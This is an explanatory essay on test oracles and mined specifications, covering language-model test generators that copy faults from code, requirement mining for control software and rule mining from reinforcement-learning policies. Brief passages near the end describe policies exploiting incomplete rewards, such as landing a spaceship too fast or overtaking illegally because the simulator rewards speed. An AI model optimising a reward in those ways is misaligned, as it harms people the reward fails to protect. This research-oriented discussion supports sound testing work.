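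### Would it help to drop the pass rule?

A model might copy the code's behaviour even without the pass rule, and Charoosaei and colleagues did not separate such copying from the effect of the rule. Other experiments have removed the rule.

In the 2024 study, Konstantinou and colleagues gave four models some Java code and a test, and asked whether the test's assertion, the line that states the expected result, was correct. Each correct assertion appeared once with the correct code and once with code that contained a small planted fault. The right answer was "yes" both times. The table shows how often the models gave it when they could see the whole class, the unit of Java code that contains the function:

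| Model | With correct code | With faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% |

All four models rejected more correct assertions when the code contradicted them, but the drop of 7 to 16 points shows that the code only partly determined their judgement. Some of the other information they used came from names. In a set of developer-written tests, the researchers replaced descriptive test and variable names with generic ones, changing "shouldThrowForExistingPath" to "test0", for example. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy then fell by up to 15 points. A good name can still describe what the programmer intended when the code is wrong.

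These models are old and the task was artificial, but later work on whole test suites supports the same conclusion. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five models write programs from task descriptions and, for each task, kept the faulty program whose fault was hardest to detect. The model that wrote the program then wrote tests. The study's tool corrected only tests that would not compile, so a test could fail on the faulty program and still be kept.

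When a model wrote the tests in the same conversation as the faulty program, the tests detected about 14% of the faults. When it started afresh with only the task description, they detected about 25%. All five models showed this difference. Giving a model the description as well as the code raised detection by only 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant, whereas removing the code raised it by about 13 points. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests didn't close the gap either. A model that is shown a working program seems to mostly stop consulting the description.

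The 25% also shows how much remains undetected. The model that wrote the tests had already misread the same description when it wrote the program, and it could easily misread it the same way again.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) used 233 real bugs, rather than artificial ones, from Defects4J, a collection of Java programs in faulty and repaired versions. One bug was in a function that should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. Java can store text in several kinds of object, and the faulty version returned "false" for two copies of "abc" stored in different kinds. A model given this code wrote a test with "false" as the expected result.

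Across 11 models, an average of 3.84% of the tests written from faulty code enforced the bug and 2.98% revealed it. When the models worked from the repaired code instead, 0.46% enforced the bug and 8.51% revealed it. Models that wrote a larger share of bug-revealing tests from repaired code also tended to write a larger share of bug-enforcing tests from faulty code (correlation 0.72). Perhaps a model that reads code more accurately also copies its faults more accurately. If so, stronger models won't necessarily solve the problem, although none of these experiments included the strongest models of 2026.

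### Hiding the code from the test writer

Because the code misleads the model, Zhao and colleagues split test writing into two steps. A model first read the code and wrote a short description of what the function should do. It then wrote tests from the description without seeing the function's code. For the text comparison bug, the description led to a test that expected "true", which exposed the fault.

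The description still comes from the faulty code, but describing the code's purpose seems to add information from what the model knows about names, conventions and similar functions. The share of bug-enforcing tests fell from 3.84% to 2.69%, and the share of bug-revealing tests rose from 2.98% to 4.50%. When the model also had to look for mistakes before writing the description, the figures improved to 1.91% and 4.98%. One small drawback was that the share of tests that failed on both versions rose from about 16% to 18%. Adding the description while leaving the code visible barely helped.

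Zhao and colleagues read the 318 descriptions that each of two models had written, and found that 15% of one model's and 21% of the other's preserved the original bug. More than half of the functions for which the models wrote a test that enforced the bug had one of these descriptions.

A requirement that comes from people would remove this route altogether. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, tested the idea on ten real bugs from one Java library in Defects4J. For each bug, they compared the faulty and repaired code, wrote a requirement in ordinary language, and built a reference oracle from it by hand. Five models received the requirement and the names they needed for their code to compile, but no source code or examples. Each wrote its own oracle, which the researchers compared with both the reference oracle and the actual program:

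| Model | Agreement with the requirement's oracle | Agreement with the program |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.9% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3 | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| Qwen-3 | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-3n | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B (nine bugs) | 66.2% | 64.4% |

Four of the five models wrote oracles that matched the requirement more often than they matched the program, as an independent oracle should. An oracle copied from the program would match the program every time. The two rates differ by only two or three percentage points, but the difference could not have exceeded 4.2 points, because the reference oracle and the program agreed in 95.8% of cases.

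A tool could not simply trust these oracles. In the same figures, DeepSeek-V3's oracles disagreed with the program in about 14% of cases, while the reference oracle disagreed in about 4%, so at most three in ten of the model's alarms could have pointed to a real violation of the requirement. Results also varied widely between bugs. Every model handled a time zone rule perfectly, but none did well on a rule about choosing a number type by counting digits.

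Ma and Eisty call their study a pilot, and its ten bugs from one library support only tentative conclusions. They also wrote the requirements after seeing the repairs, so each requirement covered exactly what the program had got wrong. A requirement written before the bug was known might not have covered it. Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, warn that public collections such as Defects4J are probably in the models' training data, so a model may have reproduced the repaired behaviour from that data. The same concern applies to Zhao and colleagues' results. The rise from 14% to 25% in the 2026 experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues is better evidence for hiding the code, because those task descriptions existed before the faulty programs.

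### Asking about the tests that fail

Another remedy is to keep the failing tests and ask someone about them. In *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025) gave two models faulty Java code and an input that triggered the fault, and asked for the missing assertion. When the models were shown the whole class, about 54% of the attempts produced a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code. The models didn't have to find the input, which is hard, but the result shows that a model can write a test that contradicts the code it is given when the test isn't required to pass.

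*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta has used in its development work to generate failing tests, which Harman and colleagues call catching tests. In one version, a language model reads a proposed change with its title and summary, infers what the change should achieve, and lists ways it might go wrong. The system plants each fault in the old code and generates tests that fail with the fault but pass without it. It then runs these tests on the proposed change. A failure means the change has altered some behaviour, perhaps on purpose.

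Automatic filters removed many likely false alarms and cut human review by about 70%. The team then sent 41 engineers a short message asking whether the change in behaviour was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. An engineer could dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, which seems worth the time to avoid four serious failures.

The engineer's answer is the outside standard, because only the engineer knows what the change was for. The system can't find faults that were already in the old code and remain after the change, because its tests must pass on the old code. If the shop charged $108 both before and after a change, no test would fail and nobody would receive a message.

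### Planting faults to measure circularity

Coverage, the share of lines that a test suite runs, is the usual way to judge generated tests, but it can't show whether they are circular. In the 2026 experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests ran between 95% and 99% of the lines on average, whether or not the model had seen the faulty code alongside the description. But the tests were much worse at finding faults when the model had seen that code. A test that enforces a fault has to run the faulty line, so it raises coverage as much as a good test does.

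Planting known faults gives a direct measure. The tester starts with a version that they take to be correct, plants a fault, generates tests from the faulty version, and runs them on both versions. If E is the number of fault-enforcing tests and R the number of fault-revealing ones, a simple measure of circularity is:

c = E / (E + R)

This is the share of fault-enforcing tests among those that separate the two versions in either direction. It ignores weak and invalid tests, so one should report how many of those there were as well. A collection of real bugs with known repairs can take the place of planted faults. Applied to the counts from two of the studies above, with averages per model for Zhao and colleagues, the formula gives:

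| Study and source of the tests | E | R | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charoosaei and colleagues, faulty SciPy code | 587 | 90 | 87% |
| Charoosaei and colleagues, faulty Qiskit code | 281 | 81 | 78% |
| Charoosaei and colleagues, faulty pandas code | 1,614 | 455 | 78% |
| Zhao and colleagues, faulty code | 138 | 104 | 57% |
| Zhao and colleagues, model's description of the code | 113 | 187 | 38% |
| Zhao and colleagues, description after a search for mistakes | 87 | 230 | 28% |
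| Zhao and colleagues, repaired code | 16 | 304 | 5% |

The two studies used different languages, models and faults, so only comparisons between results from the same study are reliable. A strict pass rule would make R zero, and c would then be 100% for any suite with at least one fault-enforcing test.

To find out whether a generator would write tests that treat a fault as correct behaviour, one has to plant the fault before generating the tests. Mutation testing, a long-established technique, also plants faults, but usually after the tests exist. The tester generates tests from the correct code, makes small edits to the code, and counts how many edits cause a test to fail. A generator that copied the code's every output as the expected result would score very well. It would record the shop's correct price of $110, and its test would fail as soon as an edit changed the price to $108. Given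 the faulty program first, the same generator would record $108, and its test would fail when someone corrected the price. Mutation testing therefore measures how well tests detect changes from the code's present behaviour.

The method works for any mined rule. The owner of the warehouse robot could make it drive too fast on a chosen number of passes, mine the rules again, and check whether they flag those passes. The owner caused the speeding and so would know which passes the rules should flag.

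The evaluators know only about the faults they planted. If the starting version already contains a fault, the procedure treats it as correct and counts a test that exposes it as invalid. The result is also less informative when the planted faults are less realistic. Tests that catch an inverted check may still miss a misunderstanding of the contract.

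## Requirements mined from control software

Control software, such as the program that changes gears in a car, runs continuously alongside a physical machine. Whether it works well depends on quantities that vary over time, such as speed and pressure. Its requirements are often vague, and in *Mining Requirements from Closed-Loop Control Models*, Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2013) give the examples "better fuel-efficiency" and "signal should eventually settle". Engineers usually test such software on a closed-loop model, a simulation in which the controller and the machine respond to each other. Jin and colleagues built a tool that mines precise requirements from this simulation.

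*Mining Requirements from Closed Loop Control Models*, by Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues, derives requirements from the design they are meant to check. In slides about the project, the researchers raise the objection that engineers are supposed to check a design against its requirements. They reply that the requirements for a controller's performance often haven't been identified by the time the design exists.

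### A formula with a blank in it

The tool writes its rules in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. The simplest statements compare a quantity with a number, as in "speed < 120". The operators "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "until" (U) specify when statements hold, and each can take an interval in seconds. For example, □[0,10](speed < 120) means that the speed stays below 120 for the next ten seconds.

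Suppose a car has cruise control, and each gear change briefly disturbs its speed. If v is the actual speed and r is the speed the driver has set, both in km/h, an engineer could write:

□( gear change ⇒ □[T,5]( |v − r| < 1 ) )

The formula requires the speed to settle within T seconds of every gear change, which means it stays within 1 km/h of the set speed from T seconds after the change until 5 seconds later. The engineer supplies the formula and leaves T blank for the tool to fill in. Jin and colleagues call such a formula a template.

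STL also measures how comfortably a run obeys a formula. For a run with one gear change, and with t counting the seconds since that change, the measure is:

ρ = min over t from T to 5 of ( 1 − |v(t) − r| )

If the largest speed error during that interval is 0.8 km/h, ρ is 0.2 and the run narrowly satisfies the rule. If the largest error is 1.5 km/h, ρ is −0.5 and the run breaks the rule. A search program can use ρ to tell which of two runs that satisfy the rule came closer to breaking it, then look for worse runs near that one.

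### Proposing a value and trying to break it

The tool fills in the blank by repeating three steps:

1. It sets T to the smallest value that fits every simulation so far.
2. It varies the inputs, such as the accelerator position, in search of a run that breaks the rule.
3. If it finds one, it adds that run to the simulations and returns to step 1. Otherwise it stops and reports T.

The first step is quick because a speed that settles within 0.9 seconds also settles within 1.0. The tool can start with one value that works and one that fails and keep testing the midpoint until the gap is small enough. The second step takes most of the time because it needs many new simulations.

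Suppose the first few simulations of the car settle after 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 seconds. The loop might then continue like this:

| Round | Proposed T | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 s | On a steep hill, the speed settles after 1.4 s |
| 2 | 1.4 s | With full throttle on the hill, it settles after 1.8 s |
| 3 | 1.8 s | No violation in 1,000 simulations |

The tool reports that the speed settles within 1.8 seconds. Like the strict miner that set the warehouse robot's speed limit, it returns the worst value it has found. Unlike that miner, it also searches for worse values, much as DICE searches for calls that break its rules. Chen, Sabato and Kong (2016) made this search more efficient in *Active Requirement Mining of Bounded-Time Temporal Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They say that the system satisfies the resulting requirement "but only barely".

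As with the robot's limit, the result is the worst behaviour found, which may or may not be acceptable. If a fault made the car take 4 seconds to settle, a better search would only make the tool more likely to report 4 seconds.

The description is also only partly certain. The run that took 1.8 seconds proves that the rule with T = 1.4 is false, but 1,000 failed attempts don't prove that the rule with T = 1.8 is true. Hoxha, Dokhanchi and Fainekos (2015), in *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore have their tool report only the values that fail. They point out that no algorithm can always decide whether a given value holds for the kinds of system they consider.

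The journal version of Jin and colleagues' paper shows how much the answer can depend on the search. Jin, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Mining Requirements From Closed-Loop Control Models*, mined the shortest time that a simulated automatic transmission stays in second gear. They ran the search from different numbers of random starting points:

| Starting points | Simulations | Shortest stay found |
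|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 | 1.05 s |
| 100 | 243 | 0.137 s |
| 1,000 | 1,246 | 0.059 s |

After the first search, an engineer would have believed that the transmission always stays in second gear for at least a second. The true minimum time may be even shorter than the last figure.

### What the tool found in an engine

The 2013 paper begins with the same transmission and an assumed requirement that the car never exceed 120 mph or 4,500 engine rpm. In simulation, the car exceeded both limits. Mining then gave limits of 155 mph and about 4,858 rpm, which are about 29% and 8% above the intended ones.

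Where engineers can't change the design, Hoxha and colleagues recommend something close to adopting the mined limits, saying that "the guarantees provided should be updated". That is reasonable if customers use the guarantee to learn what to expect from the car. But updating it doesn't make the car safer, and somebody still has to decide whether a car with the weaker guarantee is good enough to sell.

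The more important case was an experimental controller for the air supply of a diesel engine, with over 4,000 blocks in its simulation. Jin and colleagues first mined a rule for the highest pressure in the intake manifold, which distributes air to the cylinders, after a sudden change in fuel injection. The search found pressures above the first seven proposed limits but none above the eighth, after 7,000 simulations and 13 hours. They report no faults found using this rule.

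They then mined how long the pressure took to settle near its target, using a template with blanks for the time and the remaining error. The control designers told them to make the time as short as possible, provided the error stayed within 10% of the signal's amplitude. After four rounds, the tool returned a settling time close to the end of the simulation, and the error was still above the tolerance. The pressure was oscillating and had not settled.

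The designers had not expected this oscillation and confirmed that it was a real bug. A wrong value in a lookup table, a list of precomputed numbers that the controller reads instead of calculating them, had caused it. The designers corrected the behaviour and simplified the model. When Jin and colleagues mined the new version, over 100,000 simulations produced no such oscillation.

A mined value led engineers to a fault, even though the value came from the faulty controller. The loop found a bad run that ordinary testing might have missed, but the tool would still have reported the result as a requirement if the oscillation had been harmless. The designers needed their own tolerance, and their knowledge that the pressure should settle, to recognise the result as a bug.

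### What a reader has to know

Many researchers expect people to catch such errors by reading the mined rules. For example, *Challenges of Applying Formal Methods to Automotive Control Systems* describes mined rules as "de facto" specifications, which an engineer then refines into requirements. The diesel engine example shows that this can work, but that error was easy to spot because a settling time as long as the simulation is absurd. If the wrong table entry had only doubled the settling time, the rule would not have stood out.

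The 2015 paper gives an example from a model that controls the ratio of air to fuel in a petrol engine. When the user chose to minimise the error first, the ratio settled to within 0.005 of its target after 1.405 seconds. When the user chose to minimise the time first, it settled to within 0.0075 after 1.244 seconds. Both results look like ordinary requirements, but a reader who doesn't know what the engine needs can't tell whether either is good enough.

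A mined time can also be harmless even when it looks like a fault. A stay of 0.059 seconds in second gear looks like one because rapid gear changes make the ride jerky, but it occurred during a shift from first gear through second to third. Jin and colleagues used a variant of the rule to look for brief shifts from first to second and back to first, or from third to second and back to third, which they call definitely undesirable. They found none. The engineer has to know which sequences matter, because the mined time doesn't show this.

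Other errors go unreported because no template covers them. In the air-fuel model, the largest deviation above the target was 0.00878, while the largest below it was 0.00976. An engineer who mined only deviations above the target would have missed the larger error. Jin and colleagues drew most of their templates from discussions with designers, so a mined rule in this field combines outside knowledge of what to measure with a number taken from the system.

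### How well people read the formulas

Readers also have to understand the formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 people, some of whom knew formal logic. Each person saw the starting position of a simple capture-the-flag game on a grid and an STL rule restricting how the blue team could move, then decided whether blue would win with every plan that obeyed the rule. A rule was wrong if no plan could obey it or if it allowed blue to lose.

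On average, people answered 45% of the questions correctly, compared with about 33% from guessing among the three answers. They did much better on valid rules, but were wrong more often than right when a rule allowed blue to lose. This is the worst kind of mistake for someone checking mined rules, because a rule that reflects a flaw in the system also permits bad behaviour. People who knew formal logic scored somewhat higher, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. Translating the symbols into English did not measurably help.

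These participants had the outside standard, since they knew that blue was supposed to win. They made their errors when working out what the rule allowed. A real reviewer faces that difficulty and also has to know what the system should do.

In a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked some participants to draw example paths before answering. To call a rule valid, they had to draw three winning paths that obeyed it, and to call it invalid, one losing path that obeyed it. There were now only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. Participants who drew no paths scored 62%, those who drew paths scored 66%, and those whose paths the software also checked against the rule scored 67%. The differences were not statistically significant. Three winning paths don't show that a losing one is impossible, and people may have stopped looking for a losing path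 after drawing three winning ones.

Both experiments used an unfamiliar game, mostly untrained people, and formulas longer than "settles within 1.8 seconds". An engine designer reading a short rule about a familiar engine should do better. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a reviewer's approval as strong evidence, especially when the rules are long.

Having the software find the revealing example may help more. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing reviewers runs that only just satisfy a rule. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that takes any STL formula and generates a run that satisfies it, so that the writer can see where the formula differs from what they meant. The researchers, who have backgrounds in logic, found the tool useful for correcting their own formulas, though they did not measure the benefit. The mining loop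 already produces suitable runs, because the last run to break a proposed rule only just satisfies the next. In the invented example, an engineer could look at both the number and a plot of the car struggling up the hill for 1.8 seconds. For the diesel engine, a plot of the pressure made the oscillation obvious.

### Learning from runs that people have labelled

People can also label each run as normal or anomalous before the mining starts. The miner then searches for a formula that the normal runs satisfy and the anomalous ones violate. Suppose engineers label the cruise control runs that settled after 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 seconds as normal, and those that took 1.4 and 1.8 seconds as anomalous. A rule with T = 1.1 separates the two groups. Without the labels, the earlier loop would produce T = 1.8, which all five runs satisfy.

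Saveri and Bortolussi (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data*, search for the whole formula in this way, not only its numbers. They score each candidate φ by how widely it separates the two groups:

G(φ) = (mean ρ of normal runs − mean ρ of anomalous runs) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

In tests on five collections of labelled runs, the method's formulas misclassified between 0% and 7% of the held-out runs. One collection contained force measurements from a robot, with 44 normal runs and 26 in which a part had collided with something. The formula for this collection had an error rate of about 1%. For a simulated train, the error rate was about 3%. The train formula accepted all the normal runs, so its errors were anomalous runs that it also accepted, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a safety check.

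The labels provide an outside standard here, so they can expose a systematic flaw. Even if the robot collided in most of its runs, the miner could learn a formula that rejects collisions, because the method doesn't treat common behaviour as correct. But the formula can only be as good as the labels. If the engineers had grown used to slow gear changes and labelled them normal, the formula would allow them. In another of the five collections, the method perfectly separated people keeping still from people moving about, although neither group was doing anything wrong. The same limits would apply to labelled runs of an AI agent.

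### Rules for systems that learn

Recent work applies the same kind of logic to self-driving systems and systems that learn. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) mines rules about both the order of events and how a program transforms its data. It presents this as a step towards agents that act in an environment, mine rules from the resulting traces and use the rules to refine themselves. Such an agent would need outside information about which traces show good behavior, or it could turn its repeated mistakes into rules and then train on them.

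*FixDrive* (2025), which repairs the behaviour of self-driving systems, takes its rules from outside the vehicle. It checks simulated drives against the traffic laws of China and Singapore, which earlier researchers had translated into a language based on STL. A simple rule in this language is □(speed < 60), which means that the car's speed must always stay below 60 km/h. A car that speeds on every drive would break this rule on every drive.

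## Rules mined from game-playing and driving policies

Traffic laws cover only some driving decisions. They don't specify when a car should change lanes to pass a slow lorry, for example. Similarly, most computer games have no complete list of correct moves. Engineers often train policies for such tasks by reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for how well the policy is doing.

After each action the policy takes, its environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A run from start to finish is an episode. Training changes the policy by trial and error so that it collects as much reward as possible, usually with less weight on later rewards:

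R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.95, a reward 14 steps later counts about half as much. Many policies estimate Q(s, a), the expected discounted total reward after taking action a in state s, and take the action with the highest estimate.

In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) present LEGIBLE, a method that mines rules from policies of this kind and uses them to find weaknesses in the same policies. Their main example is PAC-Man, a game in which a character eats pellets in a maze while ghosts hunt it. A pellet earns 10 points and finishing the level earns 500. Touching a ghost subtracts 500 points and ends the episode, unless PAC-Man has recently eaten a capsule, which makes the ghosts vulnerable for a while and worth 200 points each. Every step subtracts one point, to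 encourage speed.

### A rule about walls

LEGIBLE first records 600 episodes. LIME then estimates which features of a situation influenced the policy's choice by varying the situation slightly and checking how the choice changes. A rule-learning program uses these estimates to search for two kinds of rule. To learn when the policy goes north, for example, it compares situations in which the policy went north with those in which it did something else. To learn when the policy avoids going north, it looks for situations in which north had the lowest Q-value. LEGIBLE tolerates a few exceptions, keeping a rule if it is at least 90% accurate on a separate set of recorded decisions and applies in at least 1% of situations.

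One rule mined from a small PAC-Man level is "do not go north if there is a wall to the north". The rule is sensible, because a character that walks into a wall stays where it is and wastes a step, but it is of little use as a check on the policy, which already follows it. It also doesn't specify what the policy does at a wall to the east.

### Rotating the rule

The next step uses a metamorphic relation, which states how a program's output should change when its input changes in a particular way. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) credits T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu with proposing tests of this kind in 1998, and gives the example of a program that squares numbers. Nobody needs to know the square of 7,316 to know that −7,316 must have the same one. Gross and colleagues write the general form for a program P and inputs x and y roughly as:

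r_in(x, y) ⇒ r_out(P(x), P(y))

If the inputs are related in the stated way, the outputs must be too. A correct program always satisfies a true relation, but a faulty one may too. For example, a program that returned 0 for every number would pass the squaring test.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests whether Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human, gives equivalent positions the same rating. Rotating or mirroring a board can't change who is winning if there are no pawns and no castling. Leela rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Across 200,000 positions, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In each of these cases, at least one rating must be wrong, but the test can't show which.

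LEGIBLE extends the mined rules using relations that Tappler and colleagues wrote. One relation describes a 90-degree clockwise turn, which replaces north with east, east with south, south with west and west with north. It changes the action and every feature that gives a direction, including the positions of walls, food and ghosts. Applying it repeatedly to the wall rule produces matching rules for walls to the east, south and west. For driving, the relations extend a rule about one nearby vehicle to the others, and derive rules for moving into the right lane from rules for moving into the left lane.

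### Enforcing the rules and counting the points

LEGIBLE then lets each group of extended rules override the policy. If exactly one rule for taking an action applies, the program forces that action. Otherwise it removes every action that a rule forbids and takes the remaining one with the highest Q-value. Suppose PAC-Man has a wall to its east, and the policy's Q-values are 52 for east, 50 for north and less for everything else. The policy alone would move PAC-Man into the wall, but the rules forbid east, so PAC-Man goes north.

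The researchers ran each group of rules for 250 episodes in PAC-Man or 100 in the driving simulator, and compared the average reward with what the policy earned without rules. A statistically significant increase revealed a weakness in the policy. LEGIBLE then went through the successful groups one by one, adding each to its collection if doing so raised the reward further.

Tappler and colleagues trained five policies in each of six PAC-Man levels and five driving environments. As a comparison, they also tested random rules, which had the same lengths and used the same feature values as the mined rules but had no relation linking them. The averages were:

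| Environment | Mined groups revealing a weakness | Random groups revealing a weakness | Reward without rules | Reward with mined rules | Reward after twice the training, without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Man, small | 13% | 1% | 1,024 | 1,269 | 1,018 |
| Small, no capsules | 11% | 3% | 451 | 636 | 448 |
| Medium | 8% | 4% | 1,340 | 1,601 | 1,371 |
| Medium, no capsules | 9% | 0% | 841 | 1,050 | 789 |
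| Original size | 16% | 0% | 1,591 | 2,014 | 1,552 |
| Original size, no capsules | 14% | 3% | 785 | 1,195 | 796 |
| Highway | 5% | 14% | 41.7 | 110.4 | 68.9 |
| Highway, fast version | 12% | 20% | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Merging | 16% | 24% | 23.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| Intersection | 12% | 0% | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 11% | 6% | 361 | 777 | 499 |

Between 5% and 16% of the mined groups revealed a weakness. The 5% figure is weak evidence, because the researchers used a 5% significance threshold, at which up to one group in 20 would seem to help even if none did. The rewards are more convincing, because they rose in all eleven environments, and in ten of them the gain was more than four times its standard error. In the eleventh, the intersection, the gain was marginal and could be due to chance.

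Doubling the training time hardly changed the PAC-Man scores, so more training was unlikely to correct these weaknesses. In the small and original-sized levels, one useful group came from a slightly narrower version of the wall rule, "do not go north if there is a wall to the north and the nearest food is not that way". In the original-sized level, the policy had also learned to avoid walls to the south, but only when several other conditions were met, such as the nearest food being to the east.

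### Where the outside information comes in

LEGIBLE mines its rules from the policy, but the relation and the verdict come from elsewhere. A person wrote the relation, knowing that a wall blocks movement equally in every direction. Without the relation, LEGIBLE could enforce only the original rule, which would change very little because the policy already follows it. The verdict comes from the environment's reward. Without the reward, LEGIBLE could show that the policy treats northern and eastern walls differently, but not which treatment was the mistake.

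In LEGIBLE, a mined rule is only a suggestion, and it has to earn points in the game before anyone acts on it. The warehouse robot's mined limit of 1.6 m/s had neither safeguard.

The results for random rules support this reading. On both highways and in merging traffic, random rules revealed weaknesses more often than the mined rules did. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their relations may not fit these environments well, or that the policies already generalise well and have faults of other kinds. Either way, the reward can show that a rule helps even if the rule didn't come from the policy. With mined rules, though, an engineer can trace a weakness back to one original rule and one relation, which makes the weakness easier to understand.

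A bad mined rule will usually fail this test. Suppose a policy handles ghosts sensibly except that it runs north towards dangerous ones. The miner may learn "go north if there is a ghost to the north", which the relation will extend to the other three directions. PAC-Man then runs into more ghosts, the reward falls, and LEGIBLE leaves the rules out. LEGIBLE therefore avoids certifying the flaw but also fails to report it, because it counts only improvements. One could also test the opposite of each mined rule, as Engler and colleagues advised for rules mined from code. Blocking the move north towards a dangerous ghost would raise the reward and expose the flaw.

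### A flaw that looks the same from every side

The rotation relation can't expose a mistake that a policy makes in every direction. If PAC-Man chases dangerous ghosts to the north, east, south and west alike, the rotated rules match what it already does. Enforcing them leaves the reward about the same, so LEGIBLE finds no weakness.

Tappler and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained other PAC-Man policies with PPO, a different learning method. These policies chased ghosts so aggressively that they often ran into dangerous ones. The researchers noticed this by watching games, and the mined rules helped them explain it. In the small level, 78% of the rules mined from PPO policies mentioned ghosts, but only 21% included a condition on whether a ghost was vulnerable. For policies trained with the original method, the figures were 82% and 60%. A person who knows the game can see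 what the PPO rules are missing, but rotating the rules would not add it. Enforcing rules also works poorly for methods like PPO, so the last step of LEGIBLE was not much use here.

The reward reflects this flaw, because each collision subtracts 500 points. But no rotated rule changes how the policy behaves around dangerous ghosts, though a random rule might by luck.

Gross and colleagues used a relation that depends less on the policy's own behavior. Their policy had to balance a pole on a moving cart. If it succeeded from a difficult starting position, it should also succeed when the pole started closer to upright. They found over 100 cases in which it succeeded at the harder task but failed the easier one. Whether the pole falls is a standard independent of the policy, so this test can expose a flaw without any mined rule. It would still miss a policy that failed both tasks, because failing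 both doesn't violate the relation.

### When the symmetry is wrong

The person who writes the relation can also make a mistake, such as assuming that a chess position and its left-right mirror image are always equivalent. The king and queen start on different squares, and this matters for castling. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses mirrored positions to test how language models evaluate chess. In 349 of 500 pairs, the original position had castling rights that the mirrored one could not have, so the two were only approximately equivalent. Before using a pair to judge a model, the test checks it with Stockfish, a strong chess engine, and keeps it only if Stockfish gives both positions similar ratings.

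In LEGIBLE, a wrong relation usually does little damage, because it produces rules that lower the reward. It can do much more harm when engineers build the symmetry into the policy, as they may do to fix the kind of weakness LEGIBLE finds. If the network's structure forces its action to turn with the situation, a policy that learns to avoid northern walls automatically avoids the others and needs less training.

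*Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong. An agent moves towards a goal across a grid with fixed obstacles, but observes only its own position and the goal's. Rotating those two positions by 90 degrees leaves the obstacles where they were, so rotating a good move in the same way can cause a collision. The PAC-Man relation avoids this problem because the policy observes nearby walls, and the relation rotates them along with the action.

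A local error of this kind can spread, because the policy estimates the value of each position from the values of the positions that follow. If the wrong symmetry causes an error of at most δ in one step of this calculation, the final estimates can be wrong by as much as:

δ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.95, that is 20 times the original error. As Chang and colleagues added obstacles, the strictly symmetrical agents got worse much faster than the others. In a simulated robot-arm task, where collisions and joint limits broke the symmetry, strictly symmetrical training became unstable or collapsed.

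The remedy is to use the symmetry only where it holds. Two models learn to predict what will happen after each action, but only one is constrained to respect the symmetry. Where their predictions differ by an unusually large amount, the agent switches to an ordinary policy that doesn't use the symmetry. This works because both models learn from what happened in the environment, so an obstacle affects the unconstrained model's predictions even if nobody knew it was there. The agent performed well regardless of the number of obstacles.

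Data can also help find a better relation. *MIRROR* (2026) compares robot policies that learned to imitate recorded actions in four tasks, such as opening a drawer. Plain imitation succeeded in 80.5% of attempts on average. Adding a hand-designed symmetry lowered the success rate, while adding symmetries learned from recordings of robots at work raised it to 85.1%.

### Harm that earns no penalty

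Even with a good relation, LEGIBLE can evaluate rules only by what the reward measures. Gross and colleagues give the example of a spaceship that hits the ground at high speed because its reward put too much weight on landing quickly. Extending the rules of the spaceship's policy and keeping those that raised the reward could make it land even faster.

A wrong relation and an incomplete reward can combine to produce a bad correction. Suppose a country's law forbids overtaking on the right, but the simulator rewards only speed and penalises only crashes. A policy has learned to overtake on the left, and the mirror relation adds a rule for overtaking on the right. With that rule, the car gets past slow traffic sooner and earns a higher reward, so LEGIBLE would report the policy's lawful habit as a weakness and change it.

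For the same reason, the fourfold rise in reward on the fast highway does not necessarily mean that the guided policy drove more safely. A simulator's programmers at least set its reward separately from the policy, whereas a reward learned from the policy's own actions or from a similar model's judgements might repeat the policy's mistakes.

### Household robots that take the long way round

Other researchers use metamorphic relations to judge a policy's decisions directly, without mining rules first. In *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested four models that steer a robot through a simulated home in search of an object, such as a pillow. Nobody had worked out the shortest route for every search, so they ran each search twice, the second time with a change that should not shorten the route. If the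 second route took fewer steps, the first had been longer than necessary.

In one case, a robot took 367 steps to reach a toilet. When the researchers gave it an extra place to visit on the way, it took 113. They applied each kind of change to 200 searches, with these average results across the four models:

| Change in the second run | Second route was shorter |
|---|---|
| The robot heads for a different object for the first quarter of the route | 33.6% |
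| The robot takes one unrelated action halfway through | 20.3% |
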